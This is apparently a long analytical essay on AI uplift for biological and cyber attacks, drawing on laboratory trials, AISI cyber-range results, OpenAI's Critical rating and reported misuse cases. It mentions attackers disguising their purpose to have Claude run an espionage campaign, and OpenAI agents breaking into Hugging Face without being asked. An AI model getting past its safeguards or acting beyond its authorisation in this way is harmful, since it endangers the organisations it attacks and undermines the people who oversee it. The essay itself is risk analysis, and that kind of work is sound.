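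| Where people stopped | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials and the wrong method | 4 |
| Made the right choices but failed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

On the new count, 12 of the 29 people who had any chance of succeeding did so, or 41%. On the original count, 12 of 56 people with the right materials had succeeded, or 21%, and clumsy laboratory work seemed to explain nearly all the other failures. Nearly twice as many people failed after making a wrong choice (31) as after making the right ones (17). Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

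If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. Rodriguez and colleagues don't claim this, because nobody can know whether the 31 who chose wrongly would have made another mistake in the laboratory. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more able, so the others might have had a lower success rate even with perfect advice.

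A wrong choice also doesn't show whether the error came from the model or the participant. Some participants asked vague questions or left out information the model needed, and others may have ignored good advice. Of the 29 who made the right choices, 17 still failed, so practical skill clearly mattered. The reanalysis makes it likely that wrong choices and a lack of practical skill both held people back, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

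Rodriguez and colleagues also compare the 2025 models with newer ones. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that had serious consequences in the trial, and that they handle badly written questions much better. They conclude that a future trial could find greater uplift. That is a reasonable inference, but a novice who gets a correct answer from a newer model may still not believe it or carry it out properly.

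Newer models also still give imperfect advice when nobody has told them what to look for. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the real records of drug-discovery and genomics projects up to the point where a laboratory had to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. The criteria came from what the laboratory did, so an agent could lose marks for a different but equally sensible idea. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the necessary knowledge, which suggests that this weakness may not last.

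### Smaller laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

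With so few people, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt was allowed, four of the five people with the model had succeeded. The paper's figures for the other group are inconsistent and imply either two or three. Experts also helped anyone who was stuck, so the study is a poor guide to what novices could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues present it mainly as a test of how to run such experiments.

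The study's observations may be more useful than its numbers. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but most found it distracting and went back to text. It also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to fix that problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. None of these difficulties fundamentally limits what an AI adviser could do.

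Other evidence is mixed. A controlled laboratory trial that Anthropic ran in 2025 with eight people found no evidence of uplift, according to Gupta and colleagues. Transformer reports that internal studies by the UK's AI Security Institute found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That is worrying if true, but it shows uplift only if people without AI succeed less often. In the Active Site trial, some tasks that experts expected to be hard turned out to be manageable with an internet connection.

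### What a superintelligence would change

A superintelligence could presumably eliminate the bad advice. It would choose the right materials, explain itself at the user's level and ask for any information it lacked. In the trial, 31 of the 65 people who failed to assemble DNA made a wrong choice that a superintelligence should have caught. It might also have helped many of the 17 who never requested materials.

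Better advice could also reduce the need for tacit knowledge. Some of this knowledge, such as what unhealthy cells look like or which small deviations matter, is hard to find only because nobody has written it down. A system that watched through a camera could point these things out as they happened, much as a mentor does. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that demonstration taught them things that text did not. The user would still have to practise to build muscle memory, but a good coach shortens the practice, and a superintelligence might find a procedure that needs less dexterity.

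An attacker faces other obstacles however good the advice is. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long pathway. The attacker still has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Suppliers may refuse an order, for instance after screening the requested DNA.

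Laboratory work is also hard to speed up. The Los Alamos volunteers had to stop on each of the first two days and wait overnight for bacteria to grow, and no adviser could have made the bacteria grow faster. Testing takes even longer when a weapon is new. Chan and colleagues note that no published study has shown an AI system designing a novel human pathogen that researchers then made and validated. A superintelligence might predict a pathogen's behaviour well enough to skip most experiments, but it would need either extremely good existing data or some way of collecting more.

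How much these obstacles matter depends on the requester's resources. A lone person with little money may be unable to get the materials. A well-funded group or a state can work around that problem, so RAND (2026) recommends raising the cost of an attack and the chance of getting caught. A superintelligence could help by finding cheaper methods or planning a project that attracts less attention, and it might help the requester earn the money. Intelligence can therefore help with physical obstacles by reducing the materials, time and money a project needs, but it cannot reduce them to nothing.

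### Robots and hired help

Automated laboratories could do the physical work for the user. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, in which AI models control a two-armed robot that grows cells about as well as people do. Of the novices with AI models, 31% failed at this general kind of work. In another test, a robot assembled DNA correctly by following instructions written by an OpenAI model.

People still contributed a lot to the most impressive demonstration so far. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments, which a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks carried out. Over six months, the project cut the cost of making a common test protein from $698 to $422 per gram. Scientists chose the problem and set the limits, and GPT-5 worked out the details of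 the experiments. The largest improvement came when the scientists gave GPT-5 internet access and analysis tools while also improving the materials, so the result cannot show how much of that improvement was due to the model.

A malicious user with a robotic laboratory would not need the skill to do the work by hand, but would need access to the laboratory. Few individuals own one, and a company that rents out time in its laboratory can ask about the purpose, inspect the instructions and refuse the work. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, accepts that robotics could reduce the competence an attacker needs. This reduction would be much more dangerous if capable machines were cheap enough to keep at home, or if companies rented them out without checking what customers were making.

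Hired specialists could supply the missing skill too, but any of them might become suspicious and tell someone. The requester would have to deceive them as well as get past the AI system's safeguards, or find specialists who shared the aim. Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists but still failed.

An AI agent might eventually arrange all of this for its user. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological-weapons project on its own, obtained biological materials for one, or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent. A superintelligence that could act in the physical world, as Nielsen imagines, might do the work itself, and the user's lack of skill would then hardly matter.

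### Whether the 2025 results carry over to later systems

Later models may provide more uplift, partly because they make fewer of the mistakes that the models of 2025 often made in their advice. People are also becoming more used to working with AI. In the trial, 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, although photographs would seem an obvious way to ask what had gone wrong. A co-author of the trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), adds that others could take months to build tools that make a model more useful, so a trial held soon after the model's release would miss their effect.

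The participants with models had also got further through most of the tasks when time ran out. In a longer trial, a small lead at each step might have resulted in more of them finishing than in the other group.

The case against starts with a failed forecast. Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Many experts expected this to translate into success in the laboratory, but for the main outcome it did not. The higher test scores since then, and the large gain that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based biology tasks, may also fail to translate.

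Hong and colleagues also found that participants who used the models heavily were no better at growing cells than those who used them little. Heavy users may have been the ones who were struggling, so this doesn't prove that the models were useless, but it weakens the claim that people would have succeeded if they had used the models more. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think them less helpful, while those without models became more convinced that they were missing out.

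Both cases give reason to expect some improvement from better models, but neither shows how much. The strongest reason to expect a large improvement is that many novices failed because of errors that an AI adviser can correct. The strongest reason to doubt that such an improvement would let novices build a weapon is that the trial left out most of what happens before and after the laboratory work. Even a 100% success rate on its tasks would not show that novices could manage the purchasing, scaling up and release.

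More trials would narrow the uncertainty about the next few generations of models. The METR article proposes one roughly every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a leading set of biology test questions. But it took four people more than a year of full-time work, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Developers still rely largely on written plans. The trial of Beam that Reflection AI published in 2026 included no laboratory work, though the company says it is at an early stage of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

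Novices may also be the wrong people to test. Someone with a biology degree can ask better questions and recognise a bad answer, so the same model might help that person more. According to Enikos.gr's *MI5*, Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, is more concerned at present about organisations and states that already have trained scientists and laboratories, because AI strengthens their expertise without having to replace it. Trials with such people would be harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and research on new agents is dangerous. Nobody has run them yet, so the best laboratory evidence is about novices.

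## Cyberattacks, which the system can carry out itself

An agent can carry out nearly every step of a computer intrusion because no laboratory work is involved. It can search a network for weaknesses, write software that exploits them, and copy or destroy what it finds. It can also tell quickly whether a step has worked, and trying again takes little more than computing time.

The requester's own skill therefore matters less than it does in biology. Many attackers can already break into poorly protected systems, so AI helps them mainly by making attacks cheaper, faster and more numerous. The average cost of a successful intrusion is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If a skilled team spends $5,000 on each attempt and succeeds one time in five, each success costs $25,000. An agent that succeeds only one time in twenty but costs $50 per attempt reduces that to $1,000,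 so it could do far more damage for the same money despite being less skilled.

### Tests on simulated networks

AISI tests agents on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks that an agent tries to take over. The Last Ones is a 32-step, 20-hour attack on a company network that starts with exploring the network and ends with complete control of it. AISI also used it to compare open and closed models.

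Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version never got past the ordinary office computers in that range.

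Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and results were still improving at that limit. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that an attempt of this size costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whether or not it succeeds.

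AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. The designers of The Last Ones deliberately left a route open. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, so an agent has to find its own. Two OpenAI models did so in every run they completed, according to results AISI published on 1 December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs.

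| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models received only the goal of gaining administrative control of the fictional company's research systems. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. At $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for 59 runs.

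AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take human experts. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time, so the tasks are too short to show its limit.

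### What the simulations leave out

The Last Ones test has no active defenders, and an agent is not penalized for setting off security alerts. A real intruder who set off the same alerts might be locked out within minutes. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against a well-defended network.

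Zero Energy is more realistic but still has important gaps. It ran automated protection on individual computers, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work properly in the simulation. The network had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside, so the result is much weaker evidence about whether an intruder could get into a network than about what it could do once inside.

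AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That fairly describes the models' abilities, since a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve the results. But the findings may overstate the models' chances against a real company, because a competent security team might stop them.

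Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, draws a similar distinction in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK business networks without human help.

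AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off. A malicious user would have to get past those safeguards or wait for an open model of similar ability, which the NCSC expects in 2027. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, though that matters less when an agent can complete the whole attack alone.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, has a level called Critical for cybersecurity. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities* explains that a model reaches it by doing either of two things without human guidance:

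- developing working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world systems
- planning and carrying out an entire attack on a difficult target when given only a general goal.

In September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra produced working exploits far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol when tested on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in a browser engine. Astra also found and used two undisclosed flaws during the test. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself.

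Some outside evidence supports the designation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found a flaw in a common browser and developed an exploit for it. But Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, so this exploit alone would not have given an attacker control of an ordinary computer. AISI considers its Zero Energy results consistent with the Critical rating, according to ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*.

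The Critical level describes what a model can do, which may be much more than an ordinary customer can get it to do. OpenAI's published results come from a version with special access for cybersecurity work, and the default version is more restricted. The definition also doesn't specify how much harm an attack must cause. A model could meet it by breaking into a series of well-protected companies that society doesn't depend on.

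In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is also evidence of what agents can do outside simulations. No malicious user asked them to do it, so the incident doesn't show misuse.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign. The company was highly confident that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies, and broke into a small number of them (Knutsson, *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine*).

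The human attackers built the software that let Claude work as an agent, disguised the purpose of the work, and approved major decisions. Claude examined the targets' systems, wrote exploits, collected passwords, and sorted the stolen data by value. It also documented its work for the attackers to use later. Anthropic's investigators estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude sometimes invented passwords or mistook public information for secrets.

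The share of work that a model does is a poor measure of uplift. If human labour was the only thing limiting the group, handing over 80% to 90% of it would allow the same number of people to run five to ten times as many operations. But the group was well resourced and might have broken into the same organisations without AI, only more slowly. Its members may also have made the decisions that mattered most, even if these took little time.

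Anthropic's account also warrants some caution. The company could see what Claude did but had a less direct view of the attackers' other work, so its estimate of Claude's share of the campaign is uncertain. Outsiders would need the campaign's records to check that estimate. Anthropic also sells Claude and promotes it for cyber defence, which gives it an interest in how people see both the threat and its response. The reported errors and low number of breaches make the account more credible, since neither makes the product look better.

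### Criminal attacks in 2026

In 2026, Seoul police arrested seven people in a South Korean gang suspected of breaking into more than 90 organisations, including hospitals, universities and businesses, between September 2025 and October 2026. The suspects allegedly stole 8.2 million records and threatened to publish data from 38 of the organisations. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that the gang is suspected of using AI on 60 of its targets.

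The alleged ringleader had no degree in information technology, but he had carried out simulated attacks for a security company. The number of attacks grew considerably after he began using AI heavily in August, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*. The gang still needed people to phone victims and pressure them, and it recruited these callers online. It demanded a total of 360 million won (about $272,000), but only one victim paid, handing over about $226, according to Cybernews' *South Korea hackers net $226 from extortion attempt*. AI seems to have made the break-ins much easier without making the extortion any more successful.

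Another South Korean case suggests what one person can now do with AI. Between late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into services belonging to several financial organisations and left records of the attacker's own AI sessions exposed online. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* describes how researchers used these records to reconstruct the attacks. In them, the attacker used several AI models, asked where criminals sell stolen Korean data, and requested a résumé that presented the campaign's results. The records don't prove that the attacker worked alone, but they are unusually direct evidence of how a criminal uses these systems.

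The attacker directed the agents with ARTEX, an open-source tool that a developer released in July 2026 for security teams to test their own networks. It connects to whichever AI model the user chooses. The FBI has warned that criminals and spies around the world have used it since at least August, and that some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* adds that the tool lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and small groups run several campaigns at once. Its activity can trigger alerts, but defenders have little time to respond.

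Most of the organisations that attackers target in this way seem to escape. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* gives figures for two large campaigns that used ARTEX, both linked to Chinese groups:

| Campaign | Targets | Confirmed breaches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack through the software company ConnectWise | Over 2,250 customer environments | At least 162 | About 7% |
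| Espionage by the group Vapor Panda | Over 200 organisations | At least 9 | About 4.5% |

The true shares could be higher, because investigators may not have found every breach. There is also no comparable figure for the same groups without AI, so the table can't show whether AI raised or lowered their success rate. It does show that an attacker who can make thousands of attempts doesn't need a high success rate.

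The NCSC has also seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and could do nothing that ordinary attackers couldn't. The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* explains. This assessment covers attacks with the models that criminals could get in 2026. Zero Energy suggests that the best models can now also find routes that their testers didn't know about.

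### Whether an attack could be catastrophic

Stolen records and ransom demands are costly, but a catastrophic cyberattack would have to disable something a society depends on, such as electricity or water, for long enough to do lasting harm. Recent attacks on physical equipment show that hackers can reach many sites at once and still do limited damage.

In October 2026, hackers overrode the temperature controls on refrigerators at about 700 sites in France, mostly supermarkets. They caused at least 15 fires and destroyed food, and the total cost may reach tens of millions of euros, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The hackers also targeted several small hydroelectric plants, with "moderate effects", according to MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge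 attacks* (2026). A later attack affected refrigerated blood supplies, but staff noticed the rising temperatures in time to prevent serious consequences.

It is unclear whether the attackers in France used AI, according to Rediff News' *Cyberattacks result in food spoilage across European supermarkets*, and they may not have needed it. Kevin Tellier, a security engineer, said that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this". The attack is therefore better evidence of how vulnerable the equipment was than of how much AI helps attackers.

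The main argument that cyberattacks would not cause a catastrophe is that people can usually repair or replace computer systems, and can often manage without them in the meantime. In November 2026 a cyberattack disrupted the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. The prime minister said that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, although investigators had not confirmed this. Many online services went down for days, but the department kept making regular benefit and pension payments, took urgent cases by telephone and restored its systems in stages. There would be no equivalent way to disconnect and restore the victims of an engineered disease.

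The opposing argument is that an attacker may be able to disable equipment at all of a company's sites at once, while engineers have to repair it one site at a time. Companies save money by managing equipment at many sites through one central system, but an intruder who controls that system can reach every site. In Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*, Tellier explains that industrial equipment is also hard to update because it has to run continuously, and that technicians must visit some refrigeration units one by one.

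Recovery also takes much longer if the attack continues. Suppose an attacker disables 1,000 sites and engineers can restore 100 a day. If the attacker then stops, recovery takes 10 days. If the attacker disables another 80 sites a day, it takes 50 days, and at 100 a day it never finishes. Today's attackers seldom sustain attacks at that rate, but a superintelligence might if it found new flaws faster than defenders could fix them. Several weeks without electricity across a country could kill many people through the loss of clean water, heating and medical care.

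Attackers' motives have probably limited the damage so far, because extortionists need victims who can pay and governments fear retaliation. A doomsday cult with the same access might therefore do more damage than past attackers have. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects criminals to use AI-powered malicious software against the country's critical infrastructure by 2028, but its forecast is about ransomware, which criminals use to make money.

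Even so, a cyberattack is less likely than a pandemic to cause what Bostrom counts as the devastation of civilisation. It would have to disable many different computer systems in many countries and keep them disabled while people worked to replace them. One malicious request might be enough to start such a campaign, but the superintelligent system would then have to keep overcoming their efforts for months or years. A shorter attack could still contribute to a larger catastrophe, for instance by shutting down hospitals during an epidemic or stealing an AI system that its owner had kept from the public.

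## What changes if defenders ask first

A company that trains a new AI system usually has it for weeks or months before its customers do. In that time, its staff can ask the system how a malicious person might use it and how to stop them. They can pass the answers to governments, software companies and health agencies, which can prepare before the system goes on sale. By the time a malicious user asks for help causing a catastrophe, the software flaw they would exploit might already have a patch, and the DNA supplier they would order from might already know to refuse.

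Defenders have already done something like this on a small scale. A study in *Science* in October 2025 found that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders. The researchers worked entirely on computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous. According to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, the screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the study appeared.

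Whether defenders could repeat this with a superintelligence depends on how long they have a capability before malicious users obtain it, whether a defence exists, and how quickly they can put it in place.

### LeCun's case and the replies to it

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, expects defenders to have more powerful AI than attackers because well-intentioned people are "considerably more numerous and well-funded". In an interview with The Hub before a public debate on AI in Toronto in June 2023, he accepted that malicious people with powerful AI are a danger, but said that people have had countermeasures against bad actors for as long as they have had technology. He gave the example of social media companies, which already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

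Defenders do have more resources, but the content moderation example is less reassuring because a health system may fail completely if it misses one engineered disease, whereas a platform that misses one violent post in a thousand has still done most of its job.

LeCun also assumes that progress will be gradual. He told The Hub that engineers will first build systems much less intelligent than people and then improve them step by step. He said it is science fiction to think that somebody will switch on a machine that instantly surpasses humans. If he is right, defenders will have had nearly equivalent systems for some time before malicious users get each new one.

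In his FAQ, Bengio agrees that AI could help defend against misused AI, for instance by detecting pathogens, improving cybersecurity and tracking fraud. He also agrees that many safe systems of comparable intelligence would help counter a dangerous one. But he says that the defending systems must be safe and aligned, that research on them has to grow massively, and that he would not rely on this protection alone.

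He worries most about a sudden jump, in which someone finds a better algorithm, runs it with the computing power that companies already have, and gets a system far more intelligent than any other. Its handlers would have "something like dynamite in their hands", so he wants a committee to decide what anyone asks it in the first tests. Well-intentioned people would still outnumber malicious ones after such a jump, but everyone except the handlers would have inferior AI.

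Bengio's formula for the overall risk includes the probability that existing defences would protect humanity from a superhuman system with a catastrophic goal. If that probability rose from 50% to 95%, his estimate of the risk would fall by a factor of ten. He and LeCun can therefore agree that defence matters and still disagree by a lot about how much danger remains.

Hinton has compared publishing the parameters of the largest models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops. LeCun has long supported open release. Hinton's objection weakens LeCun's reassurance, because when the best model is open, malicious users get it on the same day as everyone else. Defenders would still have more people, computers and money, but they would no longer have better AI.

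### A timing test

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the time between when a capability first appears in the leading systems and when nearly everyone has it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that each capability becomes cheaper to reproduce over time, and so harder to keep from people. She therefore wants society to use the buffer to strengthen its defences.

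Whether the buffer is long enough comes down to a comparison. Suppose the clock starts when the first system able to give catastrophic help exists. Defenders win if:

time to find a defence + time to deploy it < attackers' delay in getting access + attackers' preparation

The table gives three illustrative cases, in months. The four-month delay is at the short end of the measured lag of open-weight models, and the other figures are invented.

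| | Find | Deploy | Defenders' total | Access delay | Preparation | Attackers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, prompt updates | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Software, machines unpatched for a year | 1 | 12 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Biology | 1 | 24 | 25 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

If machines are updated promptly, software defenders finish a month before attackers are ready. If some machines go without the patch for a year, attackers have eight months to break into them. In biology, attackers are ready 15 months before the defence is.

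Deployment takes most of the defenders' time in all three cases, so faster thinking barely helps. Even if a superintelligence found the biological defence in a day, defenders would still be 14 months late. To be in time, they would have to deploy the defence in under nine months or keep the system from attackers for more than 19 months.

Bengio's sudden-jump scenario is worse for defenders. If the first person to control the system is malicious, the access delay is zero. Attackers then need only one month in software and six months in biology, so defenders lose even when everybody updates promptly.

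A patch can also help attackers. Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, says in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that a newly released patch gives an attacker a complete blueprint for exploiting the flaw it repairs. In the first case, defenders release the patch after one month and finish installing it after four. An attacker who can use an ordinary model to work backwards from the patch doesn't have to wait for the new system. If preparing the attack takes a month, it is ready after two months, when many machines still lack the patch.

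The test may be too pessimistic in other respects. It assumes that defenders do nothing until the system exists, but they could begin work on many defences today. It also treats incomplete defences as useless, although patching 95% of machines would prevent most of the damage from an ordinary attack, and a partial defence against a disease could slow its spread.

### Whether better AI on both sides favours defence

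The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must invest to succeed compared with how much a defender must invest to prevent it. Simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks in Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) suggest that growing investment by both sides favours offence when investment is low and defence when it is high.

A small example shows why this could happen in software. Suppose a program has ten flaws. The attacker and the defender independently have the same chance of finding each one, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds any flaw the defender missed.

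| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

The danger is greatest when both sides are moderately good at finding flaws. If both are poor at it, the attacker seldom finds any, and if both are excellent, the defender has usually already fixed whatever the attacker finds. According to TechTarget, Anthropic expects something similar from models like Claude Mythos Preview. The company thinks they will eventually help developers write much safer software, but that there are new risks while flaws are found quickly and patched slowly.

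The good result in the last row of the table requires the defender to repair the flaws it finds. If each side finds 99% of the flaws but the defender repairs only half of those it finds, the attacker gets in 99.9% of the time. More capable AI would then have made the program far less safe than it was when neither side could find many flaws.

Biology fits this model less well. A program has a limited number of flaws, and a repair removes one from every copy that receives it. The human body has weaknesses that no update can repair, and a vaccine against one engineered virus may do nothing against the next. Defenders might still gain an advantage through measures that work against many diseases at once, but there is less reason to expect that better AI on both sides would be enough to give them one.

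### Problems that a head start does not solve

Defenders have to cover every target all the time because attackers can choose a single target and moment. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* adds that attackers can keep trying after they fail, and that one defensive failure could lead to a global catastrophe. It finds only one advantage for defenders, better access to money, equipment and open science, and warns that cheaper biotechnology and AI could erode it.

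The number of targets matters to LeCun's argument about funding. Suppose a group spends $1 million on an attack that could hit any of 500 cities, and protecting one city costs $20 million. To protect every city, defenders must spend $10 billion, or 10,000 times as much as the attackers. Rich countries could afford that once, but if a superintelligence could suggest 50 such attacks, each needing its own defence, the bill would be $500 billion.

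Some attacks may have no affordable defence. It may also take a more capable system to prevent a disaster than to cause one, just as it takes more skill to put out a chemical fire than to start it. In that case, defenders who asked first would learn about the danger but would have to wait for a better system to find a defence. This could take several years instead of one month, while attackers gained access to the existing system.

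Asking also creates dangerous information, because a thorough answer to "how could someone misuse this?" is a list of attacks that somebody could steal or leak. Software researchers who find a flaw tell the maintainer privately and usually wait 90 days, or until a patch is ready, before publishing. The DNA-screening researchers did much the same. If an attack has no remedy, publishing it is unsafe however long researchers wait, and even telling the people who need to prepare increases the number who could misuse the information.

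Finally, defenders may not like the system's answer. It could conclude that the only reliable protection is to monitor everyone closely, as Bostrom suggests a vulnerable world might require, or it could advise its developer not to release the system. Bengio would similarly limit access to any superhuman system that is not demonstrably safe, and put the most powerful ones under international organisations that don't serve a single company or country. Attackers would then wait longer for access, but honest users would lose access as well, and a great deal would depend on the people who control the systems.

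### Early access for software defenders

Anthropic tried a temporary version of this restriction with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it withheld the model from the public and launched Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, use it to look for flaws in important software. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic began adding more partners in June. Some observers suspected that the caution was partly marketing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

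Within about a month and a half, Anthropic and its partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company and six independent security firms checked 1,752 of the serious flaws from that scan and confirmed more than 90% of them.

Repairs depended heavily on who maintained the software. Mozilla, which pays staff to work on its Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Open-source projects often rely on a few volunteers. By late May their maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Some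 asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

The backlog was still there in the autumn. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) analysed the public ledger in which Anthropic records what happens to the flaws it finds. In early September the company counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 had a fix. It had withdrawn another 245. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) put the number of fixes at 217 in November, seven months after the project began.

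At the rate of those 202 fixes in five months, about 40 a month, maintainers would need more than four years to fix the 2,096 flaws that the September ledger listed as reported to them. The true rate is probably higher. Anthropic did not update the ledger between May and September, so it may record fixes late, and it appears to omit flaws that partners repaired in their own products. In addition, Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. But even if the ledger omitted nine out of ten fixes, most of the 26,153 findings would still be unfixed.

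Mythos Preview dramatically cut the time needed to find flaws, which left deploying fixes as the bottleneck. AI can help with deployment too. Techzine reports that organisations used Claude Security, an Anthropic product built on a less capable model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But someone must still test each patch, and the owners of the affected machines must install it.

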